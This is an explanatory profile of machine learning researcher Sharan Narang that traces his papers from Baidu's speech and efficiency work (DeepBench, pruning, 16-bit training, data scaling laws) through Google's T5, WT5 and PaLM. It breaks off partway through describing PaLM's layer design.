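# Sharan Narang: a career from Baidu Research to Google Brain and Meta's Llama models

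## Who is Sharan Narang, and what is known of his education and career?

Sharan Narang is a machine learning researcher who has worked at Baidu, Google and Meta on neural networks for speech and language, and on ways to train them faster. A neural network is a program that learns a task from examples instead of following hand-written rules, and "deep learning" is the use of such networks with many layers. His best-known work is on language models, networks trained to predict text. At Google he helped develop T5 (2019) and PaLM (2022), and at Meta he has worked on the Llama models, which outsiders can download and run. Earlier, at Baidu, he was second author of a 2017 paper which reported that the error of deep learning systems falls along a predictable curve as their training data grows.

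No reliable public source describes Narang's education or any job he held before Baidu. What is known of his career comes from papers, a few company posts and two interviews. Most of the dates are therefore publication dates, which are usually some months later than the work itself.

### From Baidu to Google to Meta

Sharan Narang's page in the computer science bibliography dblp (*Sharan Narang*) lists nothing before December 2015. That month, *Deep Speech 2* (Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues, 2015) described a speech recognition system from the Silicon Valley AI Lab, the Californian research group of the Chinese search company Baidu. Narang was one of the paper's 34 authors, so he had joined the lab by the end of 2015, and probably some time before, given the size of the project.

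Within a year he was speaking for the lab in public. On 26 September 2016 he and his colleague Greg Diamos presented DeepBench, a set of speed tests for the hardware that runs neural networks, at the O'Reilly AI Conference. Baidu Research announced it in *First Open Source Benchmarking Tool for Evaluating Deep Learning Performance* (2016). The two extended the tests on 28 June 2017, and *An update to DeepBench with a focus on deep learning inference* (Narang and Diamos, 2017) lists Baidu as their employer. The trade site The Next Platform interviewed him about the update the same day. Its article, *A Deep Learning Performance Lens for Low Precision Inference*, describes him as a "systems researcher" whose job was to make the company's models faster to train and run. Three weeks later he appeared on a podcast, the ARCHITECHT AI and Robot Show (2017), as a Baidu Research "engineer". The difference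 in title probably means little, since people in industrial AI labs commonly do both jobs.

Narang's busiest year at Baidu was 2017, with five new papers between April and December. *Mixed Precision Training* (Narang, Diamos and colleagues, 2017), published in October, has a title-page footnote that reads "Now at Google Brain", but it refers to co-author Erich Elsen, not Narang. The paper still lists Narang at Baidu, as does *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017), the December paper on training data and error.

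dblp then lists no new work by Narang for 22 months. Its only 2018 entries for him are the conference versions of two papers from 2017. His next new papers, T5 and a smaller one on a dialogue system called Neural Assistant, came out of Google in October 2019. He changed employers during that gap, probably well before the end of it, because the journal version of T5 is 67 pages long and consists mostly of experiments that would have taken more than a few weeks to run.

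On 4 April 2022, Narang and Chowdhery (2022) signed Google's announcement, *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)*, as "Software Engineers, Google Research". This is the earliest first-hand statement of Narang's position at Google. Google Research then housed the deep learning team Google Brain.

Narang left Google between April 2022 and April 2023, more likely in the second half of that period. Preprints with Google co-authors were still coming out in October and December 2022, though papers often appear after one of their authors has left. Two of his papers appeared in April 2023. UniMax, a method for balancing languages in multilingual training, was written with Google colleagues, while the other, on why the training of very large models sometimes becomes unstable, was his first from Meta. Llama 2 followed in July 2023, and his papers with Meta colleagues continue into 2025.

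Patents are a poor guide to any of these dates. Patent Leaderboard's *Sharan Narang*, a page compiled from patent records, lists three patents under Baidu and two under Google. Two of the Baidu patents issued in 2023 and one of the Google patents in July 2025, years after he had left each company. The page is more useful for ruling out a namesake. His co-inventors include Diamos and Joel Hestness on the Baidu patents and Aakanksha Chowdhery on the Google patents, and all three also wrote papers with him. Yanqi Zhou also links his work at the two companies, as an author of both the 2017 scaling paper and T5.

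### How to read the author lists

Most of the evidence about Narang's own share in this work comes from the order of authors on papers. By convention in machine learning, though not by rule, the first author did the largest part of the work, the last is often the senior person who supervised it, and those in between are listed roughly in order of contribution. Narang is listed first on four papers, which by this convention are chiefly his. Two date from 2017 at Baidu, *Exploring Sparsity in Recurrent Neural Networks* and *Block-Sparse Recurrent Neural Networks*. The other two, from Google, are *WT5?!* (2020), on training models to explain their answers, and *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021). He is listed last on a February 2025 paper with 14 authors, most of them from Meta. This suggests he had moved from running experiments toward directing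 them, but one paper is weak evidence.

The convention fails when a team lists its members alphabetically. Deep Speech 2 does this, as noted in a footnote, so Narang's position in the list gives no information about what he did. People cite the paper under Dario Amodei's name only because it comes first alphabetically. Narang is twentieth of 34 in the 2015 version and twenty-third of 39 in the next year's conference version, because three of the five added names come before his.

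Author lists that are only partly alphabetical are more informative than fully alphabetical ones. The scaling paper lists Hestness and Narang first, then the other seven names in alphabetical order from Ardalani to Zhou. This almost certainly means that Hestness and Narang did the most, though that is an inference. The mixed precision paper, a joint project with the chip maker NVIDIA, uses an asterisk to mark Narang and NVIDIA's Paulius Micikevicius as equal contributors. The order of names alone could mislead readers, because the title page groups the names by company and puts Narang first, while bibliographies put Micikevicius first and Narang second.

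An author list shows even less about who did what when the team is very large. PaLM has 67 authors, and Narang's second place clearly means something because the order is not alphabetical. Llama 2 has 68. Its list begins with three names, continues almost alphabetically from Albert to Zhang, and ends with a separate group of seven that includes Narang. People in such a group usually led the project or its teams, but the order doesn't show who led what. Finding that out requires a contribution appendix, where the team states who designed the model, prepared the data, ran the training and so on. These statements tend to be generous and a little vague, but they are still much better than guessing from positions.

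Patents also help a little, because American law counts only people who helped conceive an invention as inventors, so patents often have fewer names on them than the matching papers. Patent Leaderboard lists seven inventors, including Narang, on the Baidu patent "Predicting deep learning scaling", while the paper has nine authors. A Google patent on a way of arranging a network's layers has only three inventors, Narang, Chowdhery and Jacob Devlin, who are also the first three names on the PaLM paper.

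### The ideas behind the work

A network's parameters are the numbers it adjusts as it learns, and their count is the usual measure of its size. When Amodei and colleagues compared designs for Deep Speech 2, each network had 38 million parameters. PaLM, a little over six years later, had 540 billion, about 14,000 times as many. Performance also depends on how the parameters are arranged. In the Deep Speech 2 comparison, the Baidu team kept the count at 38 million but increased the number of recurrent layers (explained below) from one to seven, and the share of words the network got wrong on held-out speech fell from 13.55 to 10.83 percent in the plainest version of the test.

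Training sets a network's parameters by repeating one step a very large number of times. In each step, the network makes a prediction, such as a transcript for a clip of speech, and a formula measures how far the prediction is from the right answer. The training program then uses calculus to find which direction of change in each parameter would reduce the error, and adjusts it slightly in that direction. Inference means running the finished model with its parameters fixed.

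Much of Narang's early work was about reducing the computation needed to train models and the delay at inference, when trained models are in use. Researchers count the arithmetic of training in FLOPs, single operations on numbers with a decimal point. Training one Deep Speech 2 model took tens of exaFLOPs, each a billion billion operations. This took three to six weeks on a single GPU, the graphics chip on which most deep learning runs, or three to five days on the lab's system of 8 or 16 GPUs. At inference, with ten people speaking to the server at once, the Mandarin system needed no more than 67 milliseconds of computing for 98 percent of requests.

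Language models read and write text in tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. A typical model assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a text. To write, it picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. *ByT5* (Xue, Barua and colleagues, 2022), which Narang co-authored, describes models that read raw bytes, in effect single characters, instead of words or word parts. This makes sequences longer, so they take more computation to process, but the models stayed competitive and handled noisy text much better.

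A model of this kind learns in stages. In pretraining, the first and most expensive stage, it learns to predict text from a very large general collection, and picks up grammar, facts and some ability to reason along the way. Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller set of examples for one particular use. In *Understanding HTML with Large Language Models*, Gur, Nachum and colleagues (2023), again including Narang, took models pretrained on ordinary text and fine-tuned them to carry out small tasks on web pages. The fine-tuned models completed 50 percent more of the tasks than the best earlier system trained on labeled examples, and needed 192 times less data. Sometimes fine-tuning is unnecessary. Narang and Chowdhery credit OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, with first showing that a large model can pick up a task from a few examples in its input, with no change to its parameters.

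Nearly all of these models use the Transformer, a design that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. Deep Speech 2 and much of Narang's other work at Baidu used an older design, the recurrent network, which goes through its input in order and computes each state from the previous one. Because each step has to wait for the one before it, a recurrent network wastes hardware built to do thousands of things at once. For each token, a Transformer works out how relevant the other tokens are and blends in information from them, weighted by relevance. This operation is called attention, and in training the Transformer performs it for all the tokens in a passage simultaneously. The change from recurrent networks to Transformers falls almost exactly between Narang's last papers at Baidu and his first at Google.

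A scaling law is a formula, fitted to measurements, for how a model's error falls as its data, parameters or computing power grow. It is usually a power law, which means that every doubling removes the same fraction of the remaining error. If doubling the data removes a tenth, an error of 10 percent falls to 9 percent, then to 8.1 percent with the next doubling and about 7.3 percent with the one after that. Each doubling takes twice as much new data as the last and reduces the error by less. A lab can measure the curve on small models and extend it to estimate how well a large one will perform before paying to train it. The law has limits, however. According to Hestness and colleagues, a model with very little data does hardly better than guessing, and no amount of data will remove all of the error.

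## What did he work on at Baidu's Silicon Valley AI Lab?

Baidu's lab in Sunnyvale, California, focused early on scaling up deep learning. In a March 2016 post on the Baidu Research blog, Greg Diamos wrote that a good way to improve speech recognition was to scale it up on larger datasets than before. That took a lot of computing power, so the lab hired people who knew chips as well as speech experts. Diamos led its computer systems research and had earlier worked on NVIDIA's Volta graphics chip, according to O'Reilly's conference biography, *Greg Diamos*. Narang also worked on computer systems, and he and Diamos wrote four papers together in 2017, each with other colleagues.

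### Deep Speech 2

Speech recognition systems had long been chains of separate parts that experts designed by hand, such as a model of sounds and a model of pronunciation. Deep Speech 2 replaced most of these parts with one neural network. The network takes in a spectrogram, a record of a sound's energy at each pitch over time, and gives a probability to each character the speaker might be producing. In English the choices are the 26 letters, a space, an apostrophe and a blank. In Mandarin there are about 6,000, and the design needed few other changes. Amodei and colleagues trained separate networks for the two languages, using 11,940 hours of transcribed speech for English and 9,400 hours for Mandarin.

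To compare the system with people, they paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to transcribe the English test recordings, and kept the better of two attempts at each clip. On one set of news articles read aloud, the system got 3.60 percent of words wrong and the workers 5.03 percent. On noisy recordings from places such as buses, cafés and streets, the system got 21.79 percent wrong and the workers 11.84 percent. In Mandarin, the system got 3.7 percent of characters wrong on 100 short utterances and five people working together got 4.0 percent wrong, but 100 utterances are too few to settle such a small difference. On 250 utterances, the system got 5.7 percent wrong and a single transcriber 9.7 percent.

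The team also trained the same English network on different amounts of data and reported that error fell by about 40 percent with each tenfold increase. But error was 29.23 percent with 120 hours of speech, 13.80 percent with 1,200 and 8.46 percent with 12,000, so the first tenfold increase removed 53 percent of the errors and the second 39 percent. The second gain was probably smaller because the network stayed at 68 million parameters. Two years later, Narang and others at the lab studied the effect of data size on error more thoroughly.

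Narang's role on Deep Speech 2 is unknown. The paper has no contribution note and lists its authors alphabetically. His next papers are about making the same speech networks smaller and faster, so he may well have worked on the computing side.

### DeepBench and the limits of hardware

DeepBench is the first project Narang visibly led. He alone signed the launch post, *DeepBench* (Narang, 2016), and in it he thanked Diamos and three other colleagues for their contributions. The DeepBench tool times the basic operations of deep learning on different chips. The first version covered matrix multiplication, convolution (sliding small filters across an image or a sound), recurrent layers, and the exchange of results between chips that train one model together.

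Chip makers already published peak speeds, but chips rarely reach them, and how close they come depends on the operation. In Narang's launch results, one NVIDIA card managed 10.55 trillion operations a second on a convolution from face recognition and only 1.14 trillion on a recurrent layer from speech recognition. He explained in eeNews Europe's *Baidu releases AI benchmark* that models vary widely between applications but rely on a few common operations, and hardware makers can act on measurements of those operations. But DeepBench cannot measure how long a whole model takes to train. Diamos later helped present MLPerf, a broader benchmark suite, at a conference in May 2018.

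In the June 2017 update, Narang and Diamos added inference tests, including some on phones. One multiplication from speech recognition took 0.46 milliseconds on a graphics card and 213 milliseconds on an iPhone 7, about 460 times as long. They also set a minimum precision for training, under which chips should multiply 16-bit numbers and add the results in 32 bits. No chip then available could do this, so the rule was in effect a request to manufacturers.

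The lab had already trained large models with 16-bit numbers instead of the usual 32-bit ones. Narang told The Next Platform that this halved the number of graphics chips needed to train the same models. He was doubtful about using even fewer bits. Academic groups had trained small networks with one-bit and two-bit numbers, but his team could not reproduce those results on its large models. Hardware still limited the size of the models the lab could build, he said. Baidu had considered what designing its own chip would take, though not seriously. It preferred to have NVIDIA or start-ups build the right chip, using DeepBench as a guide to what Baidu needed.

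### Pruning

A trained network contains many weights so close to zero that deleting them changes little. Researchers often prune such weights after training and then retrain the network, which takes extra time. Narang, Elsen and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring Sparsity in Recurrent Neural Networks*, deleted them during the first and only training run:

1. At the start, the training program gives each weight a mask with the value 1. After every training step it multiplies the weight by its mask, so a mask of 1 changes nothing and a mask of 0 deletes the weight.
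2. From the second pass through the data, the program raises a threshold every 100 steps. It sets the mask to 0 for any weight whose size, ignoring the sign, is below the threshold.
3. A quarter of the way through training, the threshold begins to rise 1.5 to 2 times as fast.
4. Halfway through, pruning stops, and the rest of the run adjusts the weights that remain.

To decide how fast the threshold should rise, the team took an ordinary trained network and found the value q that 90 percent of its weights fall below. If the threshold rises by θ at each of n₁ early updates and by 1.5θ at each of n₂ later ones, setting θ = q / (n₁ + 1.5n₂) makes it reach q just as pruning stops. A deleted weight can return if a later update pushes it back above the threshold. At a similar final size, this gradual method did 7 to 9 percent better than deleting all the small weights at once.

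Pruning a Deep Speech 2 network from 67 million parameters to 8.3 million raised the share of characters it got wrong from 10.67 to 12.88 percent, a fifth more errors and a large increase for a product. Starting from a bigger network worked better. One with wider layers, pruned to 16.7 million parameters, got 10.25 percent wrong, slightly better than the original at a quarter of its size. A network built with only 11.6 million parameters from the start got 14.50 percent wrong.

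The abstract reports a 90 percent cut in size and a speed-up of around 2 to 7 times. The speed figures come from single matrix multiplications with 95 percent of the weights at zero, not from whole networks. For the widest layer, the kind in the 16.7-million-parameter network, the multiplication ran only 1.16 times as fast as in the original. The largest speed-up was 6.8 times, far below the roughly 20 times that the team expected from reading so much less data.

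Graphics chips handle scattered zeros poorly, especially when processing many inputs together. In the 2017 DeepBench results, a multiplication with 95 percent zeros ran 6.6 times as fast as the ordinary version for a single input, but took about six times as long for 1,500 inputs at once. In *Block-Sparse Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017), Narang, Undersander and Diamos therefore deleted weights in square blocks. Their program deletes all the weights in a block if the largest is below the threshold.

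Blocks help partly because a sparse format has to record where each surviving weight belongs. With 16-bit weights and about two 16-bit position numbers for each, this adds a memory overhead of 200 percent. Sharing the position numbers across a 4-by-4 block cuts the overhead to 12.5 percent. Chips also fetch memory in contiguous stretches, so a whole block can arrive at once, while scattered weights need many separate fetches. Newer chips such as Volta multiply 16-by-16 tiles of numbers in one operation, and scattered weights cannot fill these tiles.

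Removing weights in blocks loses some accuracy. In a test with 89 percent of the weights at zero, 4-by-4 blocks gave a character error of 17.93 percent, against 17.32 percent for weights deleted one by one and 15.36 percent for the full network. The evidence that blocks are faster is also weaker than the argument for them. Narang and colleagues timed the blocks on an older card and stored them in the ordinary sparse format, so the tests didn't include the savings from storing fewer positions or the benefit of the tile hardware. Blocks still ran faster than scattered weights on large batches, but 4-by-4 blocks ran faster than 16-by-16 ones, and the team could not explain why.

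### Training with 16-bit numbers

A 16-bit number takes half the memory of a 32-bit one, and the newest chips of 2017 could do arithmetic with it two to eight times as fast. But its range is much narrower, so any value smaller than 2⁻²⁴, about 0.00000006, becomes zero. In *Mixed Precision Training*, the joint paper with NVIDIA, Narang and colleagues combined three remedies that let networks train in 16 bits without losing accuracy.

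One technique is loss scaling. Training depends on gradients, the numbers that give the direction and size of each weight's next change, and many of them are tiny. A gradient of 2⁻²⁷ becomes zero in 16-bit form, but multiplying it by 8, or 2³, gives 2⁻²⁴, which the format can represent. The program multiplies the loss, the single figure for the network's error, by 8, and by the chain rule of calculus this multiplies every gradient by 8 too. It then divides the gradients by 8 before changing the weights. One network for finding objects in images failed to train without scaling but matched the 32-bit version with a factor of 8. Many networks needed no scaling, while a large language model needed a factor of 128.

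Another remedy is to keep a 32-bit master copy of the weights. Near 1, neighboring 16-bit numbers are about 0.001 apart, so adding an update of 0.0002 to a weight of 1 leaves it at exactly 1, no matter how many times the update is repeated. The program therefore adds updates to the 32-bit copy and makes a new 16-bit copy for the arithmetic of each step. When the team left out the master copy on a Mandarin speech network, accuracy got 80 percent worse in relative terms. Intermediate results take up most of the memory in training, so total memory use still roughly halves despite the extra copy.

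The third is the rule from DeepBench, which is to multiply in 16 bits but keep the running total in 32 and round it once at the end. A matrix multiplication adds up many products, and rounding the total to 16 bits after each addition can lose accuracy. Volta was the first NVIDIA chip with hardware for this method.

The method matched 32-bit training on images, translation and language modeling, and the speech networks did slightly better with it (1.99 percent of characters wrong in English, against 2.20 percent). The speech runs used older chips that imitated Volta's arithmetic, so they show the method's accuracy but not its speed. On Volta, DeepBench operations ran two to six times as fast when arithmetic or memory was the bottleneck. The team left the speed of whole networks to later work.

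### How error falls with data

The 2017 paper *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* tested whether the pattern from Deep Speech 2 held in other fields. Its first author, Joel Hestness, was a systems research scientist with a doctorate in computer architecture, according to O'Reilly's *Joel Hestness*. With Hestness and Narang listed first, it is unsurprising that the paper reads partly as a guide to how much data and computing to buy.

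Hestness and colleagues studied German-to-English translation, language modeling, image classification and speech recognition. For each field, they took leading network designs and a large dataset, then shuffled the data and split it into portions, each about twice the size of the last. The smallest was often around a thousandth of the full dataset. They trained networks of many sizes on each portion and kept the one that did best on separate test data. They turned off the usual techniques for preventing overfitting so that these would not mask how much a network of a given size could learn. The experiments took about 50 years of GPU time.

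For a network of fixed size, the results fit the formula

error = αm^β + γ

where m is the amount of training data. The constant α sets the height of the curve, and β, a negative number, sets how steeply it falls. γ is the error that remains when the network has no capacity left to learn more. The speech experiments show this floor clearly. A network with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at around 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million at around 860 hours. OpenAI later used a formula of the same shape, with computing in place of data, to predict GPT-4's final loss from runs with up to 10,000 times less computing, according to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023).

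If a lab enlarges the network along with the data, γ matters much less, and β alone describes the curve over a wide range of dataset sizes. Halving the error then takes 2^(−1/β) times as much data. The data column below applies this formula to the paper's exponents.

| Task | Measure of error | β | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | Cross-entropy | −0.350 | 7 times |
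| Image classification | Images wrong | −0.309 | 9 times |
| Speech recognition | Characters wrong | −0.299 | 10 times |
| Translation | Tokens wrong | −0.128 | 225 times |
| Language model (characters) | Cross-entropy | −0.094 | 1,600 times |
| Language model (words) | Cross-entropy | −0.066 to −0.070 | 36,000 to 20,000 times |

Cross-entropy is higher when the model assigns a lower probability to the right answer. In language it can never reach zero, because nobody can predict every next word, so the last row illustrates how shallow the slope is and is not a plan to follow. It also shows that the forecast is sensitive, since a change of 0.004 in the exponent nearly doubles the data needed. The fields can't be ranked strictly by β either, because β also depends on how error is measured. When the team counted an image as correct if the right label was among the network's top five guesses,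 the exponent for the same task went from −0.309 to −0.488.

Existing theory mostly predicted exponents of −0.5 or −1. An exponent of −0.5 applies when estimating a coin's bias from repeated flips, where four times as many flips halve the error. On real tasks, error fell much more slowly as data increased, and the team could not explain the exponents it found.

Better network designs and training methods did not change the slope either, although they moved the whole curve down. Two quite different speech networks had exponents of −0.299 and −0.296, and the exponents for two types of word-based language model were almost as close. If that holds generally, researchers can compare designs on small datasets, with less computation, and expect the better design to remain better on large ones. The test was narrow, though, with only one or two kinds of network in each field and no Transformers.

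The power law covers only the middle of the curve, between a region where the model is guessing and one where its error can fall no further. With fewer than roughly 25 pictures per category, the image networks misclassified about 99.9 percent of pictures, as if picking at random from the 1,000 categories. With enough data, mistakes in the labels and real ambiguity in the task stop further progress. Hestness and colleagues reached that point only on toy problems, so their data cannot show where it lies for speech or language.

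Models also have to grow with the data, but more slowly. The best model size rose as a power of the amount of data, with exponents from 0.57 for images to 0.92 for one set of character-based language models. Most of the word-based models had an exponent of 0.69, which means that ten times the data calls for about five times the parameters. The computation for one pass through the data grows roughly with data times parameters, so it would increase nearly fifty-fold.

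This gave the lab's efficiency work a new justification. Sparse networks and low-precision arithmetic can reduce accuracy, by up to 20 percent in the paper's example, but they free computing power for larger models and more data, which could make up for the loss. Offsetting a 20 percent rise in error takes about 1.8 times the data on the speech curve but more than 13 times on the curve for word-based language models, so the tradeoff is much worse for those models.

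The largest runs are the weakest part of the evidence. Some took six weeks, others ran out of memory, and in several fields the error drifted above the line as the datasets grew. The team attributed this drift to networks that were too small or badly tuned, and more tuning closed much of the gap for the language models. That explanation is plausible, but extra tuning mainly where the points miss the line also tends to make the line look better than it is.

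Later work extended the idea to far larger language models. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, including Amodei, found power laws in parameters, data and computing. They recommended training very large models on relatively modest amounts of data. DeepMind revised this advice in favor of more data in its 2022 "Chinchilla" study.

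## What did he contribute at Google Brain?

At Google, Narang moved from speech to written language. He started in a supporting role on T5, which Colin Raffel led, and was then first author of two papers that built on it. Within three years of T5, he was second author of PaLM, then one of the largest language models in the world.

### T5

By 2019, researchers commonly pretrained a Transformer on unlabeled text and then fine-tuned it for one task. But each group used its own data, model size and training method, so it was hard to tell which choices mattered. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2019) compared these choices under one setup. The comparison required a model that could attempt every task. BERT, Google's widely used model of the time, produces a label for each token or for the whole input, so it cannot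 translate or summarize.

T5, the "Text-to-Text Transfer Transformer", takes in text and produces text for every task, and a short prefix in the input specifies the task. For the input "translate English to German: That is good.", the correct output is "Das ist gut." To classify a text, the model writes the name of the category. Even for a test that involves rating the similarity of two sentences from 1 to 5, the team rounded the scores to the nearest 0.2 and trained the model to write them as text, such as "2.6".

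In pretraining, the model fills in blanks. A program removes 15 percent of the tokens at random and replaces each unbroken run of them with a single marker. From "Thank you for inviting me to your party last week" it might remove "for inviting" and "last". The model reads the sentence with its two blanks and writes only the missing words, which saves computation by keeping the output short. The text came from C4, about 750 gigabytes of English that the team filtered from a public archive of web pages. Their crude but effective filters included dropping every line that did not end in a punctuation mark and every page with a curly bracket, which usually meant computer code.

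For the comparison, Raffel and colleagues started from a model with 220 million parameters and changed one thing at a time. They also trained the unchanged model ten times to measure how much scores varied by chance. The original Transformer layout, with an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the output, worked best. Most versions of the blank-filling task did about equally well. Repeating a small data set 4,096 times cut the score on SuperGLUE, a collection of language understanding tests, from 71.4 to 59.3. With four times the computing power, training the same model for longer raised the score from 71.4 to 74.7, and training a model four times as large raised it to 78.0. The team acknowledged that changing one thing at a time can miss choices that only work well together, but testing every combination would have taken far too much computing power.

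The largest T5 model had 11 billion parameters and was trained on about a trillion tokens. It set records on 18 of 24 tasks and scored 88.9 on SuperGLUE, compared with 84.6 for the best earlier system and 89.8 for people. It set no record in translation, perhaps because C4 is all English. Size made the most difference, as the 220-million-parameter version of T5 scored 76.2 on SuperGLUE, almost 13 points below the largest model. In a separate experiment at that smaller size, training the original model on a trillion tokens added about 2.5 points, and the improved recipe from the comparison added another 1.7.

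An appendix describes each author's part. Raffel designed the scope of the project, wrote the paper and ran all the experiments in the main comparison. Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the Transformer, contributed many of the ideas, including the text-to-text format. Narang contributed some of the data sets and preprocessors (the code that turns a data set into prefixed inputs and text answers), ran "assorted preliminary experiments" and co-led the public release of the project's code. He based much of his own research over the next three years on that code. He is fifth of the nine authors, just after the four marked as equal contributors.

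### Training a model to give reasons

Narang and Raffel contributed equally to *WT5?!* (2020), short for "Why, T5?". They and four colleagues trained T5 to give reasons for its answers. In their running example, a reviewer writes that "we both thought the acting was terrible". If the input starts with the word "explain", the correct output is "negative explanation: the acting was terrible". Otherwise, it is just "negative". This lets the model learn from a data set in which only some of the answers come with reasons.

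The team paid workers on Mechanical Turk to judge 100 explanations from each of four data sets. Five people rated each explanation, and it passed if most of them thought it supported the answer. When the task was to decide whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, 90 percent of the largest model's explanations passed, compared with 78 percent of the human ones in the data set. The model did slightly worse than humans on movie reviews (94 percent against 99) and about the same on reading comprehension (50 against 51).

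It also outscored the human explanations on common-sense questions, by 30 percent to 16, but those explanations were often nonsense. One question asks what a girl thought boys had. The answer is "cooties", and the explanation in the data set is "american horror comedy film directed". The paper's conclusion that the model explains at "a human or super-human level" is therefore too strong.

The method saved a lot of labeling in some cases. On the sentence-pair task, 100 written explanations were enough for the model to beat the previous best score for how closely its explanations matched human ones. Copying out the supporting passages of a movie review was harder, and with about 100 examples the model's score fell almost to zero.

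Narang and his co-authors warned that the model might make up a reasonable-sounding explanation. They had grounds to worry because the model writes its answer first, so the words of the explanation cannot have helped it reach that answer.

### Retesting changes to the Transformer

By early 2021, researchers had proposed dozens of improvements to the Transformer, but the most widely used models had adopted few of them. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Narang and 15 co-authors rebuilt many of these designs in the T5 code to find out why. They kept the training settings fixed and, where possible, roughly matched either the parameter count or the amount of computation of a plain Transformer with 223 million parameters. They pretrained each design using T5's procedure, then fine-tuned it on SuperGLUE, summarization and question answering.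 Separately, they trained each design from scratch to translate English into German.

Most of the changes did not help much. Of the 51 variants in the results, only six beat the plain Transformer on pretraining loss and on all four tasks. Three use a gated activation, in which part of each layer multiplies two transformed copies of its input so that one can filter the other. Another simplifies normalization, the step that keeps the numbers inside the network in a steady range. The remaining two, mixture of experts and the Switch Transformer, have several times as many parameters but use only some of them for each token. The table shows a selection of the results, and lower loss is better.

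| Design | Parameters (millions) | Training steps per second | Final loss | SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Transformer | 223 | 3.50 | 1.838 | 71.66 |
| SwiGLU (gated activation) | 223 | 3.53 | 1.789 | 76.00 |
| RMS norm (simpler normalization) | 223 | 3.68 | 1.821 | 75.45 |
| Switch Transformer | 1,100 | 3.18 | 1.758 | 75.38 |
| Mixture of softmaxes (blends several predictions) | 232 | 2.24 | 1.821 | 76.77 |
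| Universal Transformer (reuses one block) | 84 | 0.88 | 2.053 | 70.13 |
| Dynamic convolution (replaces attention) | 257 | 2.65 | 2.047 | 58.30 |

The variants did better on SuperGLUE alone, where 28 of the 51 beat the plain model. One of them, which only swaps in a smoother activation function, had the same pretraining loss as the plain Transformer but scored four points higher. The team repeated the first eighth of each pretraining run five times to see how much the results varied, but reported no such variation for the fine-tuned scores. The plain model may have had an unlucky run on SuperGLUE, so the pretraining results are stronger evidence.

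Narang and his co-authors considered five explanations:

1. Their code might be too unusual for the changes to work in it. They thought this unlikely, because one of the Transformer's inventors had written it and it had already produced record results.
2. Their tasks might be unrepresentative, but these covered most of the common uses of the Transformer in language processing.
3. The changes might need their own training settings. The team tried 25 configurations of the Universal Transformer, and only two improved on its first result. The best cut its early loss from 2.40 to 2.265, still short of the plain model's 2.182.
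4. They might have made mistakes in rebuilding the designs. They wrote to the inventors of 12 techniques, and the six who replied all confirmed that the new versions were correct.
5. The changes might not carry over from one code base or task to another. The team found this plausible, partly because so few of the changes had caught on.

The reply on training settings is the weakest of these, since the team tuned only one design. They argued that a useful improvement shouldn't depend on careful tuning, but they chose that standard themselves, and a lab about to spend millions on a single model would tune it. The fifth explanation has some support, because several of the successful changes, including the Switch Transformer, came from people working in the same code. The paper recommends that inventors try a new design in several code bases and on varied tasks, keep the settings fixed, and report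 the average and spread of repeated runs.

Five years later, *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise at the Chinese company Tencent with 19 mostly newer changes and models of 1.2 and 3 billion parameters. Only two changes gave a clear gain at the smaller size after a strict correction for multiple tests, and one of them failed to train at the larger size. SwiGLU, one of the changes that had helped in 2021, was by then part of the standard model used as the baseline. Zhao and colleagues also found that pretraining loss can be a very poor predictor of benchmark accuracy. One change to attention raised the loss by just 2.4 percent but lowered average accuracy on 12 benchmarks by 16 percentage points.

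### Shape and design in scaling

Narang was the seventh author on two studies, by Yi Tay, Mostafa Dehghani and others, of how the effects of such choices change as models grow. For *Scale Efficiently* (2021), the team trained more than 200 versions of T5, from 5 million to 30 billion parameters. Pretraining loss depended mostly on size, as OpenAI had found, but performance after fine-tuning also depended on shape. A very wide model with 12 layers had the better pretraining score, but a narrower one with 32 layers beat it on SuperGLUE by 79.9 to 76.5. A deeper, narrower model matched the quality of the 220-million-parameter T5 with half the parameters and trained 40 percent faster.

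In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) compared ten designs at sizes from 15 million to 40 billion parameters. The best design changed with size, and the plain Transformer improved most steadily, even where it was not the best. The Evolved Transformer, found by automated search, scored slightly higher than the plain Transformer on SuperGLUE at the smallest size (57.1 against 56.9) but lower at the largest (78.3 against 81.5).

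This qualifies an encouraging result from Narang's 2017 scaling paper at Baidu, where better designs lowered the error curve without changing its slope. In the 2022 study, the slopes differed considerably. The two findings do not directly conflict, because the Baidu team varied the amount of data, while Tay's team varied model size and computation across a much wider range of designs. But a lab cannot safely assume that the best design for small models will also be the best for large ones.

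### PaLM

Training much larger models also required new software. *Scaling Up Models and Data with t5x and seqio* (Roberts, Chung et al., 2022) describes two libraries that more than 1,000 people at Google were using. The t5x library spreads a model's training over many chips. The seqio library can supply the data in a fixed order, so engineers can restart a failed run where it stopped or skip a batch that makes training unstable. Below the five lead authors, the paper lists 25 technical contributors in order of impact, with Narang second.

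In their April 2022 announcement of PaLM, Narang and Chowdhery thank the t5x team, among others, for the groundwork. PaLM has 540 billion parameters, about 50 times as many as the largest T5, and unlike T5 it has only a decoder. It was trained on web pages, books, Wikipedia, conversations and code. About 22 percent of the data was not in English, and 5 percent was code.

Google trained PaLM on 6,144 of its own TPU v4 chips, the most it had ever used for one training run. The chips were in two clusters, called pods. Each pod processed its own share of the examples, and within a pod the software divided both the examples and the model among the chips. Training used 57.8 percent of the chips' peak arithmetic speed, a record for models of this size. In DeepBench, Narang had measured how far chips fall short of their peak on single operations. Training PaLM involved the same problem, but with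 thousands of chips that also had to exchange results.

Part of the efficiency came from a change to the Transformer's layers. An ordinary layer first applies attention and then passes the result to a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. Leaving out normalization, if x is the layer's input, A is attention and F is the feed-forward network, the ordinary layer computes

h = x + A(x), then y = h + F(h)

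and PaLM's layer computes

y = x + A(x) + F(x)

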